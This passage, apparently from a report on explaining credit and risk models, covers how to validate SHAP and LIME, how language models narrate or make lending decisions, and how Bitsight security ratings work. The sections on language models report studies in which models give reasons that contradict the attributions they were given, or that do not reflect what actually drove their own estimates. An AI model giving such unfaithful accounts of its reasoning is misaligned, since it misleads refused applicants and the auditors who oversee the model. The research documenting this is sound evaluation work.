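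### Checking against a known answer

A validator can also test an explanation method on a formula for the probability of default that she has written herself, including an interaction or two. She treats the formula as a black box and checks whether the method recovers what she wrote. This is a good way to catch programming errors and samples that are too small, but it can't show that the method works on the lender's real model, which may contain interactions that nobody thought to write into the formula.

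In *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions* (2022), Bank of Spain economists Alonso and Carbó generated artificial datasets that resembled loan applications and set how much each input mattered to default. They trained boosted trees and neural networks on the data, then compared the true ranking of the inputs with the rankings estimated by SHAP and by permutation importance, which shuffles an input's values among applicants and measures how much accuracy the model loses. SHAP generally came closer to the true ranking, particularly for boosted trees, but the reliability of both methods varied a lot with the dataset and the model.

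The true ranking in this design describes the data, which may differ from what the model learned. If a neural network wrongly relies on an irrelevant input, a faithful explanation will rank that input highly and score worse as a result. Alonso and Carbó therefore ensured that their models predicted well and tested how much the models' accuracy affected the results. The comparison with permutation importance has a similar problem, because an input can change many applicants' PDs without improving the predictions. SHAP should then rank the input high, while permutation importance should rank it low.

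Alonso and Carbó's artificial inputs were also only weakly correlated, unlike many inputs in real credit files. They acknowledge this and suggest that lenders treat closely related inputs as one. Their results are for global rankings, so they are little help in judging whether an individual applicant was given the right reasons.

They chose the two methods because supervisors were already scrutinising them and lenders were using them. As evidence of lenders' use, they cite a 2022 report from FinRegLab, a US research organisation that evaluated commercial lending tools with researchers at Stanford. The Spanish study has since reached bank supervisors. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2025 version as an example of how to compare the reliability of explanation methods for credit decisions.

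### How well a simple model fits

R² is the usual measure of how well LIME's simple model fits. It is the share of the variation in the complex model's outputs that the simple model accounts for. The weighted R² is 0.96 for the eight mixtures of the invented applicant and her reference, with a neighbourhood width of 1. The simple model gives the applicant a PD of 21.6%, close to the complex model's 22%. It gives the reference applicant 1.8% instead of 5%, but this error hardly affects R² because cases far from the applicant carry little weight.

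A simple model with a low R² can still be accurate. An applicant may fall in a nearly flat region of a boosted-tree model, where small changes to the inputs barely change the PD. If nearby PDs vary by only a tenth of a percentage point, the simple model may explain almost none of that variation and still be accurate enough for any practical purpose. Operators should therefore also report the average error in percentage points.

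A high R² can be misleading, especially when an operator fits one simple model to data from its real applicants to describe the complex model as a whole. Suppose the complex model uses the card balance and the simple one uses the share of the credit limit in use. Because these two fields usually rise together, the simple model could match nearly every probability of default from the complex model and still rely on a different field from the one the complex model uses.

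### Repeating the explanation

Stability tests are easier to run because they don't require a known correct explanation, but they still depend on a clear statement of what changed between one explanation and the next.

| What changes | What stays the same | What different reasons may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| The method's random draws | Model and applicant | Too few samples |
| One input, very slightly | Model and method | A step in the model nearby, or an oversensitive method |
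| The cases behind a global ranking | Model and method | Too few cases |
| The random seed or training data | Method and applicants | Several models that fit about equally well |
| The explanation method | Model and applicant | Methods that measure different things, or an error in one |

On the second of these tests, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research that found methods such as LIME, which work by altering the inputs, more prone to instability than methods that use the model's gradient. (The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as each input changes.)

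Two statistics appear often in this work. Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same n inputs:

τ = (C − D) / [ n(n − 1) / 2 ]

C is the number of pairs of inputs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. For example, one run might rank the inputs as missed payment, card use, short history, and the next run might swap the first two. Two of the three pairs then agree, so τ is 0.33.

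Kendall's W extends the comparison to any number of rankings. As Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, give it,

W = 12S / [ m²(n³ − n) ]

where m is the number of rankings. To get S, add up each input's ranks across all the rankings, take the difference between each total and the average total, square the differences and sum them. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. Suppose a lender runs an explanation three times, and the missed payment comes first twice and card use once, with short history always last. The rank totals are 4, 5 and 9, S is 14, and W is 0.78. That sounds high for a method that changed the main reason in one run out of three.

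Neither statistic measures fidelity, since a program that always ranked inputs alphabetically would score a perfect 1 on both. Reasons that change after retraining may still be accurate, because each set may correctly describe the model it came from.

Researchers have begun to standardise these checks for lenders. *A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring* (2025) combines several stability measures for SHAP and similar methods, and concludes from synthetic and real credit data that good predictions alone do not make a model reliable.

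### One hundred versions of a credit card model

Lin and Wang measured how retraining changes a global SHAP ranking. They used 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts from 2005, about 22% of which defaulted the following month. They turned categories such as "two months late in September" into separate yes-or-no inputs, for a total of 79. They trained 100 boosted-tree models with the same settings and different random seeds. The models predicted almost equally well, with AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781.

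The top and bottom of the ranking hardly changed between models. The credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four, and a two-month payment delay in September came second in 93. The middle varied much more. For example, whether the customer had used revolving credit in August took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

W for the full ranking was 0.9775, and Lin and Wang report that such agreement is very unlikely to arise by chance. But exceeding chance is a weak test, and when there are many inputs, W can be high even if the order of some of them differs between models. With 79 inputs, W would still be about 0.98 if 22 neighbouring inputs were in a random order in every model, as long as the other 57 never moved. A lender can learn much more from the detailed ranks.

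Some features near the top also changed rank. The amount paid in September ranged from third to seventh place, and the amount paid in August from fourth to ninth. If a lender gave every refused applicant the same four reasons in order of global importance, the fourth would depend partly on the random seed. Real notices use each applicant's own attributions, which could be more or less stable, but this study did not compare them.

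Global rankings also hide rare events. An eight-month delay in April ranked last in all 100 models, but only two of the 30,000 accounts had such a delay. Global importance adds up an input's contributions over everyone, so an input that applies to few people will rank low even if it matters a great deal to them.

Lin and Wang advise lenders to scrutinise inputs with unstable rankings before using them in explanations to customers. This is sensible when choosing a model, but a US lender can't leave a principal reason off a notice because its ranking is unstable. Changing the model, for example by merging overlapping inputs, is a better remedy. The study probably also understates the instability that lenders face, because it varied only the random seed, while a lender that retrains on a new year's applicants also changes the data.

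### A near-perfect score on fraud data

Uddin and Aziz report an even higher W, 0.9912, for exact tree SHAP on a fraud model. They drew 30 random samples of 200 transactions from the test data, ranked the inputs by average SHAP value in each sample and compared the 30 rankings. The model stayed the same, so W measures only how consistent the ranking is across samples of transactions. It does not measure how the ranking would change if the operator retrained the model, and it is not comparable with Lin and Wang's figure.

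About 3.5% of the transactions were fraudulent, so an average sample contained only seven frauds, and the rankings mostly describe the model's behavior on legitimate transactions. The large number of inputs also inflates the score, W. With 431 inputs and 30 rankings, W would be about 0.9912 even if the top 90 inputs were in random order every time and only the others kept their places. Nothing suggests that this happened, but W alone cannot rule it out. An operator that plans to give four or five reasons should report how often those reasons change.

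Two neural networks did much worse, with W of 0.50 and 0.51. One was an LSTM, a network designed to process sequences of events. Uddin and Aziz also compared two ways of estimating its SHAP values on 200 transactions, and the rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.49 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship). They call this moderate agreement and take it to mean that the two methods agree on about half the rankings, but a correlation is not a percentage of matching ranks. This result does not apply to tree SHAP, for which they give no such figure.

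The explanations for a third neural network had a perfect W of 1.000, meaning their ranking never changed. However, they ranked the 64 internal numbers that the network compresses each transaction into before scoring it. Uddin and Aziz acknowledge that the result shows stability for these numbers, not for the original inputs. An investigator who learns that internal number 17 contributed most to an alert still doesn't know which facts about the transaction to check.

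Uddin and Aziz treat a W above 0.7 as high enough for regulatory documentation, but the three-run example above would pass even though its main reason changed. They also used the agreement between the LSTM's and the tree model's SHAP values to decide how much weight to give each model for each transaction. Compared with fixed weights, this raised the AUC slightly, from 0.877 to 0.884, but lowered F1, a measure that balances catching fraud against raising false alarms, from 0.509 to 0.488. They think the LSTM's unreliable explanations probably caused the drop, which is a reason to test explanations that feed into decisions as thoroughly as any other input.

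### When methods disagree

A validator can run several explanation methods on the same model and applicant instead of repeating one. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 US data scientists in technology and finance who used tools such as SHAP and LIME. Of them, 22 almost always used more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One described a refused loan for which one method showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal, while another showed it counting in the applicant's favour.

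The interviewees cared mainly about which inputs ranked highest, their order, and whether each raised or lowered the model's output. The researchers turned these concerns into six measures of agreement, such as the proportion of top inputs that two explanations share and the proportion that also have the same rank and direction. They then compared six explanation methods on four datasets, including one of 1,000 German loan applicants and one of about 4,900 US criminal defendants.

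On the defendants' data, explanation methods often chose similar top inputs but disagreed more about their order and sign. Some of this overlap was unavoidable, because any two lists of five drawn from only seven inputs must share at least three. The methods disagreed more on the German loan data, which had 20 inputs. Their disagreement over neural networks was similar to that over logistic regression, or stronger.

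Explanation methods sometimes disagree even about logistic regression, whose workings are fully known, because they measure different things. The invented two-input scorecard adds 0.6 to the log-odds for each missed payment and 2 for using the whole card limit. For an applicant who has missed two payments and uses half her limit, the gradient is 2 for card use and 0.6 for missed payments, so ranking by gradient puts card use first. Multiplying each gradient by the applicant's own value gives 1.2 for missed payments and 1.0 for card use, which reverses the order. Both calculations are correct, but the gradient depends on the units. If the lender recorded card use as a percentage, its gradient would be 0.02, and missed payments would come first under both methods.

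Counting how many methods agree is a poor way to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues found that certain pairs of gradient methods consistently agreed with each other and disagreed with other pairs. An operator that ran three closely related methods and one different one would get a majority only because the three work in similar ways. When the researchers showed conflicting explanations to data scientists and academics, in 86% of responses the participants either used arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the conflict.

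Later work has found more agreement, as well as ways to produce it. In *On Machine Learning models explainability in the banking sector*, García-Céspedes, Alias-Carrascosa and Moreno (2025) found that two versions of SHAP gave very similar results on a real credit risk database, even when inputs were correlated. They think a bigger drawback is that an applicant's explanation depends on who else is in the portfolio, which is another instance of the reference-point problem.

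*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making agreement between explanation methods a goal of training, which lets the developer control how much they conflict. This could improve fidelity if it produces a simpler model that is easier to describe. But the explanations could also come to match without becoming more accurate. Agreement would no longer be independent evidence of fidelity, so an operator using the technique would need to test fidelity separately.

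### What an attribution cannot reveal

A SHAP value does not show how an applicant's probability of default (PD) would change if she changed an input. Suppose two lenders each use a model whose only input is the share of the card limit in use. Both models give an applicant who uses 60% of her limit a PD of 15%, and both have an average PD of 10%. SHAP assigns card use +5 percentage points in both cases, because it is the only input. In the first model, the PD rises steadily with card use, so paying down to 55% would lower her PD to 14%. In the second, the PD peaks at 50% card use and falls afterwards, so the same payment would raise her PD to 16%.

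In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that the problem applies generally to methods with two properties. First, the shares given to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average over the reference cases. Second, if the model has no interactions between inputs, each input gets the share it would get if explained alone. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradient along a path from a reference case to the applicant.

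The proof shows that for any attribution and any behaviour near the applicant, some model has both. A validator might use attributions to test whether increasing an input raises the PD. The test should give the right answer both for models where it does and for models where it doesn't. The theorem implies that the test's guaranteed success rates in the two cases can't add up to more than 100%, which is the total for a coin toss.

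The result depends on assumptions that a credit validator can check:

- The input can take a range of values around the applicant's own. The theorem could extend to inputs with many separate values, but not to a plain yes or no.
- Some of the reference cases lie outside the range that the validator is asking about.
- The type of model is flexible enough to combine almost any behaviour near the applicant with almost any behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually are.

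Linear models don't meet the last condition, and most attribution methods describe them correctly. The theorem as stated doesn't directly cover boosted trees, because they are not continuous, but the card-use example works just as well with step functions. A monotonic constraint rules out the second lender's model, so the validator knows the direction of the effect without SHAP.

A worst-case proof does not show how often the methods fail in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten small neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They varied inputs by up to 10% of their range to test whether increasing an input raised the output and whether the output was sensitive to it. They then tried to predict the answers from the attributions. Predictions based on SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every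 experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, probably because these questions concern small changes near one case. The experiments did not include boosted trees, so the results may be less reliable for a typical credit model.

A zero attribution is easy to misread. In a model without interactions, an input gets an attribution of zero when its effect for an applicant equals its average effect. An applicant whose postcode has an average effect could therefore get a zero for postcode, even if the model relies heavily on postcode for other applicants. A lender would be wrong to present her attribution as evidence that it ignores postcodes.

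An explanation method is stable if its attributions change only gradually as the inputs change. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven that stable methods can fail to show an applicant how to reverse a decision. This can happen when she is close to the boundary between approval and refusal, where the direction in which her inputs need to change may suddenly switch.

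*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete, where a complete ranking puts every pair in order. The proof starts from equally accurate models that rely most on different inputs, such as the card balance in one and the share of the limit used in the other. A faithful ranking must order these inputs differently for each model, while a stable one must keep the same order for both. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the two inputs tied. A proof-checking program verified the argument's logic, but this doesn't establish how often lenders' models differ in this way. Lin and Wang's results suggest that it happens often in the middle of a ranking. Grouping related inputs is a reasonable response, though it gives up completeness.

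### One well-specified question

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what the user needs to know and, if no reliable shortcut exists, running the model repeatedly until the answer is clear. On this view, a method can be adequate for one question and useless for another, so an operator should not describe SHAP or LIME as accurate in general.

Running the model repeatedly often takes little computing time. Suppose a validator is checking whether changing one input by up to 5% of its range can move the output by more than one percentage point. If the output can't change faster than the input, Bilodeau and colleagues' formula implies that five runs at random values would detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. If ten inputs can change together, they put the number at about 20,000 because the number of combinations grows quickly, but that is still manageable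 for most credit models. For boosted trees, whose output can jump, a validator can list every value at which the model splits on an input and test one point in each interval. This gives an exact answer when the applicant's other inputs are held fixed.

A validator can answer many questions without attributions, such as whether an applicant would have passed with a lower balance, or whether changing the postcode alone ever changes a decision. SHAP is adequate for working out how a stated gap divides between the inputs under Shapley's rule. Once the lender has chosen the reference group, how to group the inputs and how to treat absent ones, the exact calculation gives the answer by definition. Fidelity then means only that the program has computed that answer correctly, which the validator can check by comparing a sampled estimate with the exact value on a small model.

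The weakness of this reply is that the legal question isn't always well specified. Regulation B, for example, leaves open how to rank factors that interact. Its commentary does describe two methods for scorecards, which can serve as a benchmark. A lender could run its own explanation method on an old scorecard and count how often the reasons match those from the official methods. Frequent mismatches would be a strong reason to reject the lender's method, but a close match would be weaker evidence in its favor, because a scorecard has no interactions and most methods describe such simple models correctly.

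## Can a language model's account of a lending decision be trusted?

Few applicants or loan officers can make sense of a table of SHAP values. According to Evite and colleagues, financial institutions are experimenting with language models that turn these values into prose for relationship managers, call-centre staff and compliance officers. A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives.

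In other systems, the language model itself assesses the borrower. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (Golec and AlabdulJalil, 2025) reviews 60 papers on language models in credit risk. One attraction is that, unlike scorecards, these models can process free text such as analyst reports and company disclosures.

A refused applicant would get a few fluent sentences from either kind of system, but errors enter those sentences in different places.

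### Where errors enter

A language model used as a narrator explains a lending decision but has no part in making it. Another model, such as boosted trees, produces the score, an attribution method divides the score among the inputs, and the narrator turns the largest attributions into prose. The attributions may describe the scoring model badly, and the operator leaves some out by passing on only the top few. The narrator may then misstate whether an input raised or lowered the score, change the order of the inputs, or add a reason that is not in the attributions. The operator can catch the narrator's errors by comparing the text with the attributions.

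A language model that assesses a borrower produces both the probability of default and the reasons for it, often in a single answer. The operator has no separate list of attributions to compare the reasons with. The model may mention high debts because people who write about refused loans usually do, regardless of what led to the probability it gave.

An operator could also ask a language model to explain another model's score without giving the language model any attributions. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) show why this is a bad idea. They trained a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model on 39,239 Lending Club loans with 24 inputs. They gave 500 cases to GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, sometimes with the correct ranking of the inputs and sometimes without.

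The language models copied the ranking almost perfectly when it was included in the prompt. The only error in 3,000 outputs was a reference to late payments in the past "2 Months" instead of "2 Years". The researchers also left the ranking out, asked the models for the four inputs that mattered most, and compared the answers with SHAP's top four for the boosted trees. The average overlap ranged from 10% to 23% across the language models. Picking four of the 24 inputs at random would give about 17%. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the overlap to between 20% and 38%.

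A language model therefore needs the attributions to explain a lending decision. But in the copying test, the model only had to list the names of factors, which is much easier than explaining to an applicant how each one affected her score.

### One audited narrative

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit-risk system and checked the explanations its language model wrote. They combined four boosted-tree models and a neural network to predict defaults in a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. They ran SHAP on 100 applicants and LIME on 50, put the results on a common scale and averaged them. They then gave the top four factors to phi-2, a 2023 Microsoft language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

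The prompt gave the PD, the application, a list of the inputs that mattered most across all applicants, and whether each of the four factors raised or lowered the risk. The researchers made the narrator always choose the most likely next word, so the same prompt would always produce the same text.

SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten top features overall but agreed only weakly on how to rank those eight, putting 20 of the 28 possible pairs in the same order (Kendall's tau = 0.43). The p-value was 0.18, so unrelated rankings would produce a result at least this strong about 18% of the time. A test on eight features can easily miss real agreement, but some of the differences were large. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owned a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP. Averaging two such rankings can produce an order that neither method supports.

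The audited applicant was a 34-year-old renter with an income of $92,000 who wanted to borrow $92,000 for a venture. The model estimated a 94% probability of default. Loan size had the largest attribution, at +0.33, almost three times the next largest, but the narrator's account omitted it. The account correctly presented renting as increasing the risk. It also presented the applicant's age, income and venture purpose that way, though all three reduced the risk according to the attributions.

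Age was not among the four factors supplied, so the narrator probably took it from the application. At most two of the three reversals therefore contradicted a direction the prompt had given for a main factor, and the third concerned age, which the narrator had added as a reason.

Pratama and Tseng partly blame unstable attributions. Income raised the PD for some of the 100 applicants and lowered it for others, in nearly equal numbers. This is a weak explanation, because an input can reasonably help one applicant and hurt another, and the prompt was meant to show which way the inputs moved this applicant's PD. They also suggest that associations from the training text, such as venture loans being speculative and young borrowers risky, outweighed the evidence in the prompt. That could explain the treatment of venture purpose and age, but people usually regard a high income as a good sign.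 A simpler possibility is that the narrator was explaining a PD of 94% and presented almost everything it mentioned as a cause.

The audit covers one applicant, so it can't show how often phi-2 fails, and Pratama and Tseng say they have not estimated a failure rate. One case is still enough to show that a restrictive prompt does not guarantee a faithful narrative.

### How often larger narrators fail

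In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) ran a broader test that shows how far phi-2's failure generalises. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on 1,000 German loan applications from the 1970s. For each of 100 applicants refused by the random forest, they gave five language models the three inputs with the largest SHAP values. They then measured how often the narratives gave the correct direction and rank for those inputs.

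| Narrator | Correct direction | Correct rank |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 67.8% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.5% | 74.0% |

All five models made the same kind of error as phi-2, but the best made it rarely. Across this dataset and three others on employment and education, 86% of the errors about a factor's direction came from presenting a favourable factor as a reason for the adverse decision. The two small models did this with more than half of all favourable factors, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This fits the idea that a weak model presents every factor it mentions as a cause of the adverse decision.

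The German data contain several such counterintuitive effects. Having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, as did a credit history labelled "critical". GPT-4o mini never described these effects correctly. *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) had already reported language models "correcting" SHAP directions that seemed counterintuitive. Applicants assessed for unusual reasons are therefore more likely to get a false explanation, even though they most need an accurate one.

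Even at the best error rate, 2%, a lender that sent 10,000 refusals with three reasons each would give about 600 reasons the wrong way round. The actual rate could be higher or lower, since the experiment used one prompt, one run per case and very old data. Newer language models may well do better.

Errors can also affect some groups more than others. GPT-4o mini always listed the checking account first, even when SHAP ranked another factor highest. The checking account was the top factor less often for women than for men, so the model identified the main reason correctly in 65% of women's cases and 90% of men's. Across the datasets, hiding protected characteristics such as sex did not remove such gaps, because they came from the other inputs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed none of these accuracy gaps between groups.

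A language model's explanation can be fluent without evidence behind it. *From XAI to Stories* (2026) evaluated 660 explanations generated with various prompts, prediction models and language models. Supplying SHAP or LIME results slightly improved only one of the quality ratings, because the language models could write coherent explanations from the context alone. The judges were also language models, so human readers might have rated the texts differently. But a reader who sees only the text has little chance of telling whether the language model was given that evidence.

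### When the language model assesses the borrower

AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) compared language models' stated reasons with SHAP attributions in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, using about 396,000 Lending Club loans with 21 inputs each. They trained boosted trees on 80% of the loans and gave the rest to three language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that had not been trained on the task. Each language model had to estimate the chance of full repayment and briefly explain its estimate.

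The boosted trees had an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.67 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.61 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Overall scores like these can hide how little a model's estimates depend on the application. Of the ten inputs that mattered most to the boosted trees, none moved Qwen's estimate by more than 2.5 percentage points on average, according to SHAP. A detailed explanation of such an estimate would describe very small differences.

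In a separate prompt, the researchers named one input at a time and asked each model whether it would affect the application positively, negatively or not at all. They compared the answers with SHAP values from 250 loans. For the lender's sub-grade, a detailed credit rating, the answers matched the SHAP values. For the debt-to-income ratio, all three models answered "negative". This matched the SHAP values for Llama and Qwen, but Gemma's showed that high ratios raised its estimated chance of repayment.

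This discrepancy is real, but it is fairly weak evidence about explanations of individual decisions. The separate prompt contained no applicant, so Gemma's answer described debt in general rather than a particular estimate. AlMarri and colleagues discuss only two inputs in detail and give no overall match rate. They also found that the language models weighted some inputs differently from the boosted trees, but that does not make the stated reasons false, because a language model could judge poorly and still describe its judgment accurately.

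SHAP is also an imperfect benchmark, partly because an exact calculation would take too many runs of a language model. AlMarri and colleagues used only four random orders of the inputs and five reference profiles, so their estimates may be noisy. Even so, they needed about 440 runs per applicant, or 110,000 in total for each model. SHAP can also combine inputs that contradict each other, such as the best credit grade and a very high interest rate, and the contradiction itself may affect the model's output.

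Even an exact SHAP value would not establish whether Gemma's answer was right for a given applicant, because of the limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved. A more direct test is to rerun the application with a higher debt-to-income ratio and everything else the same. If the estimated chance of repayment goes up, the statement that more debt counts against the applicant is false for that change. An auditor could repeat this test for a few hundred applicants with far less computation than SHAP requires.

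*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) found that, on financial data, Gemma-2-9B's own account of which way inputs pushed its answers agreed with SHAP estimates only 50.0% of the time on average, rising to 57.2% when the model was also asked for a rationale. The researchers suggest that the accounts reflect associations with the words in an input's name more than how the model used the data. An auditor could test this by replacing "debt-to-income ratio" with a neutral label and a definition, then checking whether the stated direction changes while the SHAP estimates stay the same.

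These experiments used small models, so they don't establish how well a large current model can report what drives its own lending judgments. Geng and colleagues (2026) tested larger commercial models, but those models were explaining scores they hadn't produced, so the results don't show how they would explain their own decisions. The low overlap between their explanations and SHAP does show that a language model can give plausible reasons without having found the ones that mattered.

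Asking the model to reason step by step before it answers doesn't solve the problem either. Turpin and colleagues, cited by AlMarri and colleagues, found that such reasoning can be misleading about what produced the answer. A lender that hasn't tested the stated reasons on its own applicants has little basis for putting them in an adverse action notice.

In a safer design, the language model only extracts risk indicators from text, and a tree-based model uses them to make the prediction. Golec and AlabdulJalil describe systems of this kind. The lender can then explain the prediction with ordinary methods, but someone still has to check that the extracted indicators match the documents.

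### Safeguards for generated reasons

The simplest safeguard is to replace the language model with a fixed template. The lender writes one approved sentence for each factor and direction, and a program picks the sentences that match the attributions. A correctly written program can't report a favourable factor as unfavourable. The result may read stiffly, and wrong attributions will still produce wrong reasons, but a template is probably the best choice for a short legal notice.

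A lender that wants freer prose can check it before sending it. Pratama and Tseng propose three tests: every factor in the text must be among those supplied, each factor's stated direction must match its attribution, and the text must include the largest factor. The lender should replace a narrative that fails with a template. The audited narrative would have failed all three tests. Pratama and Tseng say the tests need no further model runs, but this seems optimistic for free prose, because a program must first identify which factors a sentence refers to and the direction it gives each.

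He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, use a language model to extract the rank, direction and value of each factor from the narrative, and ordinary code to compare them with the SHAP table. If anything differs, the narrator revises the text. They tested several versions of this loop with five language models on five datasets. The best result came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the simplest version, where the narrator received feedback on which factor was wrong and how. After three rounds, the number of unfaithful narratives had fallen by 90%.

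The remaining 10% would need a template or a person. The extracting model can also make mistakes. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 results from a similar extractor by hand. Six contained an error, though only one error concerned a direction. An operator should therefore read a sample of the narratives that pass as well as those that fail.

*A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (2026) proposes using a second language model to accept the explanation or send it back for revision. This could catch problems that a comparison of ranks and directions misses. But if both models have learned the same associations, the second may accept a plausible error made by the first. It is therefore better used alongside the fixed comparison than instead of it.

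Comparing an account with a SHAP table can't test claims that go beyond the table. In the employment data, GPT-4o mini's output justified one of its reversed directions with the statement that more experience "correlates with stability and commitment". SHAP values don't explain why experience matters, so the narrator could still produce another unsupported justification after the direction was corrected. Operators can reduce this risk by instructing the narrator to leave out causes and advice, and by rejecting sentences that contain anything except the supplied facts. He and Martens also assume that the SHAP values describe the scoring model accurately, which the operator has to test separately.

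US banks have to choose these controls themselves because SR 26-2 excludes generative AI. Whichever they choose, they should store the score, the attributions, the prompt and the final text together, with the version of each model. If an applicant disputes a reason, a reviewer can use these records to check whether an error came from the attribution method or the language model.

*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a prototype that keeps the model's prediction, the SHAP evidence, the relevant lending policy and the generated text separate, and leaves the decision to a person. The prototype stores the prediction model, the SHAP explainer and the cut-off as separate files so that someone can reload them and reproduce the result. Tiwari tested the combined output on one applicant, checking that the parts were present and valid. The test did not measure how often the generated text would misstate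 the SHAP evidence.

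## How are explanations used when cybersecurity is rated or certified?

A cyberattack can leave a sound company unable to repay its debts, so some lenders want to know how well a borrower protects its computers. They can look at a security rating, a score that a rating firm keeps up to date, usually by assessing the company from outside. They can also ask for a certificate, in which a certification body confirms that a product or organisation meets stated requirements.

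Cybersecurity ratings are already available to lenders and insurers. Moody's says in its *Fortifying Risk Management with Advanced Cybersecurity Analytics Brochure* that it has built ratings from the US firm Bitsight into several products, including its credit software. BSI's sales page, *BitSight Security Ratings*, lists other uses, such as underwriting cyber insurance, checking suppliers and vetting companies before an acquisition.

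### A score from outside the company

Bitsight (2026) has published its method in a white paper. It rates hundreds of thousands of organisations every day on a scale from 250 to 900, where higher is better, and never enters their networks. Its sensors pick up internet traffic such as spam and signals from infected machines, and its probes record open ports and outdated software. Bitsight works out which internet addresses and domains belong to each company, then calculates the rating in five steps:

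1. Sort the findings into 26 "risk vectors", such as malware infections or email security, and score each one, allowing for the company's size.
2. Rank all rated companies on each vector and convert the ranks to percentiles.
3. Multiply the results by fixed weights and add them up.
4. Convert the total to the public scale and round down to the nearest ten.
5. Lower the rating for past security incidents, depending on their severity and age.

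In January 2026, signs of compromised machines carried 27% of the weight in Bitsight's cybersecurity rating, risky behaviour by employees 2.5%, and general good practice 70.5%. *Bitsight's Ratings Algorithm Update for 2026 Makes Risk Vectors More Impactful* (Al Rashid, Hadjinicolaou and Yang, 2026) describes changes that took effect on 16 July. The weight for compromised machines fell to 26%, and DMARC, a check against forged email senders, gained 1%. A new measure of how companies handle critical vulnerabilities replaced an older one and kept its 20% weight.

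Because the core of the method is a weighted sum, its results are about as easy to explain as a scorecard's. Suppose each vector's score is its percentile. A company that fell from the 80th percentile to the 40th on critical vulnerabilities would lose 8 points from the weighted total, while one that fell from the top to the bottom on DMARC would lose only 1. The company still couldn't work out the effect on its published rating, because Bitsight updates the conversion to the public scale daily.

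Bitsight rates each company relative to all the others it rates, so a company that changes nothing can see its rating fall when others improve. If a new kind of malware infects many companies at once, ratings stay about the same on average. Bitsight considers this an advantage because the companies' own practices have probably not changed. That is reasonable for someone choosing between suppliers, but an insurer could face a surge in claims while its customers' ratings were no worse than before.

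### Checking the reasons for a rating

Any rated organisation, whether or not it is a customer, can challenge the findings and the list of assets that Bitsight attributes to it. If Bitsight says that an open port lowered the rating, the company can look up the address and show that the port is closed or that the server belongs to someone else. The company can check this explanation better than a refused borrower can check an adverse action notice, which names a factor but doesn't include the record behind it.

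A lender that uses the rating can check much less of it than the rated company can. Bitsight shows the full details, such as the address of a vulnerable machine, only to the rated company and others with legal permission, because attackers could use them. The lender therefore depends largely on the company to find mistakes, and the company has little reason to report one that raises its rating. Bitsight says that most corrections to its asset lists leave the rating unchanged, and that the rest are equally likely to raise or lower it.

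Errors can also arise before Bitsight calculates the weighted sum. It uses "human and machine intelligence" to screen out false alarms and decide who owns which assets. If it wrongly assigns an infected server to a company, an accurate explanation of the sum will list the infection as a reason for the low rating. To find the error, an assessor would also need to know what Bitsight based the assignment on, such as a registration record.

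An accurate reason for a grade can reveal that the grading rule is bad. Before the July update, Bitsight gave companies without internet domains an F on SPF and a C on DKIM, two email checks, because it found no records for them. Such a company can't send email from a domain it doesn't have. A notice saying "no SPF record" would have described the calculation correctly and given the company good grounds to object. Bitsight now marks both checks as not applicable for these companies.

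Bitsight acknowledges that the method generally can't detect how a company has set up its internal network, or whether other defences make up for a weakness visible from outside.

### Do low ratings predict breaches?

Using a database of more than 16,000 incidents and ratings going back to 2015, Bitsight found that organisations with low ratings were more than five times as likely to suffer a data breach as those with high ratings. This is useful evidence, but Bitsight's paper doesn't give the underlying breach rates, so a lender can't get the equivalent of a probability of default from it. If 1% of highly rated companies had a breach in a year, slightly over 5% of low-rated ones would. If the first figure were 0.1%, the second would be about 0.5%.

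Past breaches also lower a company's rating, and Bitsight has found that one incident is associated with later ones. Some of the rating's predictive power may therefore come from a company's history of breaches rather than from its open ports or slow patching. An auditor could test this by recalculating old ratings without the adjustment for past incidents.

Bitsight says that independent third parties, including the data company IHS Markit, have verified the correlations. IHS Markit found that the ratings predict breaches, but it also describes itself as Bitsight's partner in turning the ratings into tools for investors. Its finding may well be right, but it is weaker evidence than a test by someone with no commercial interest in the ratings.

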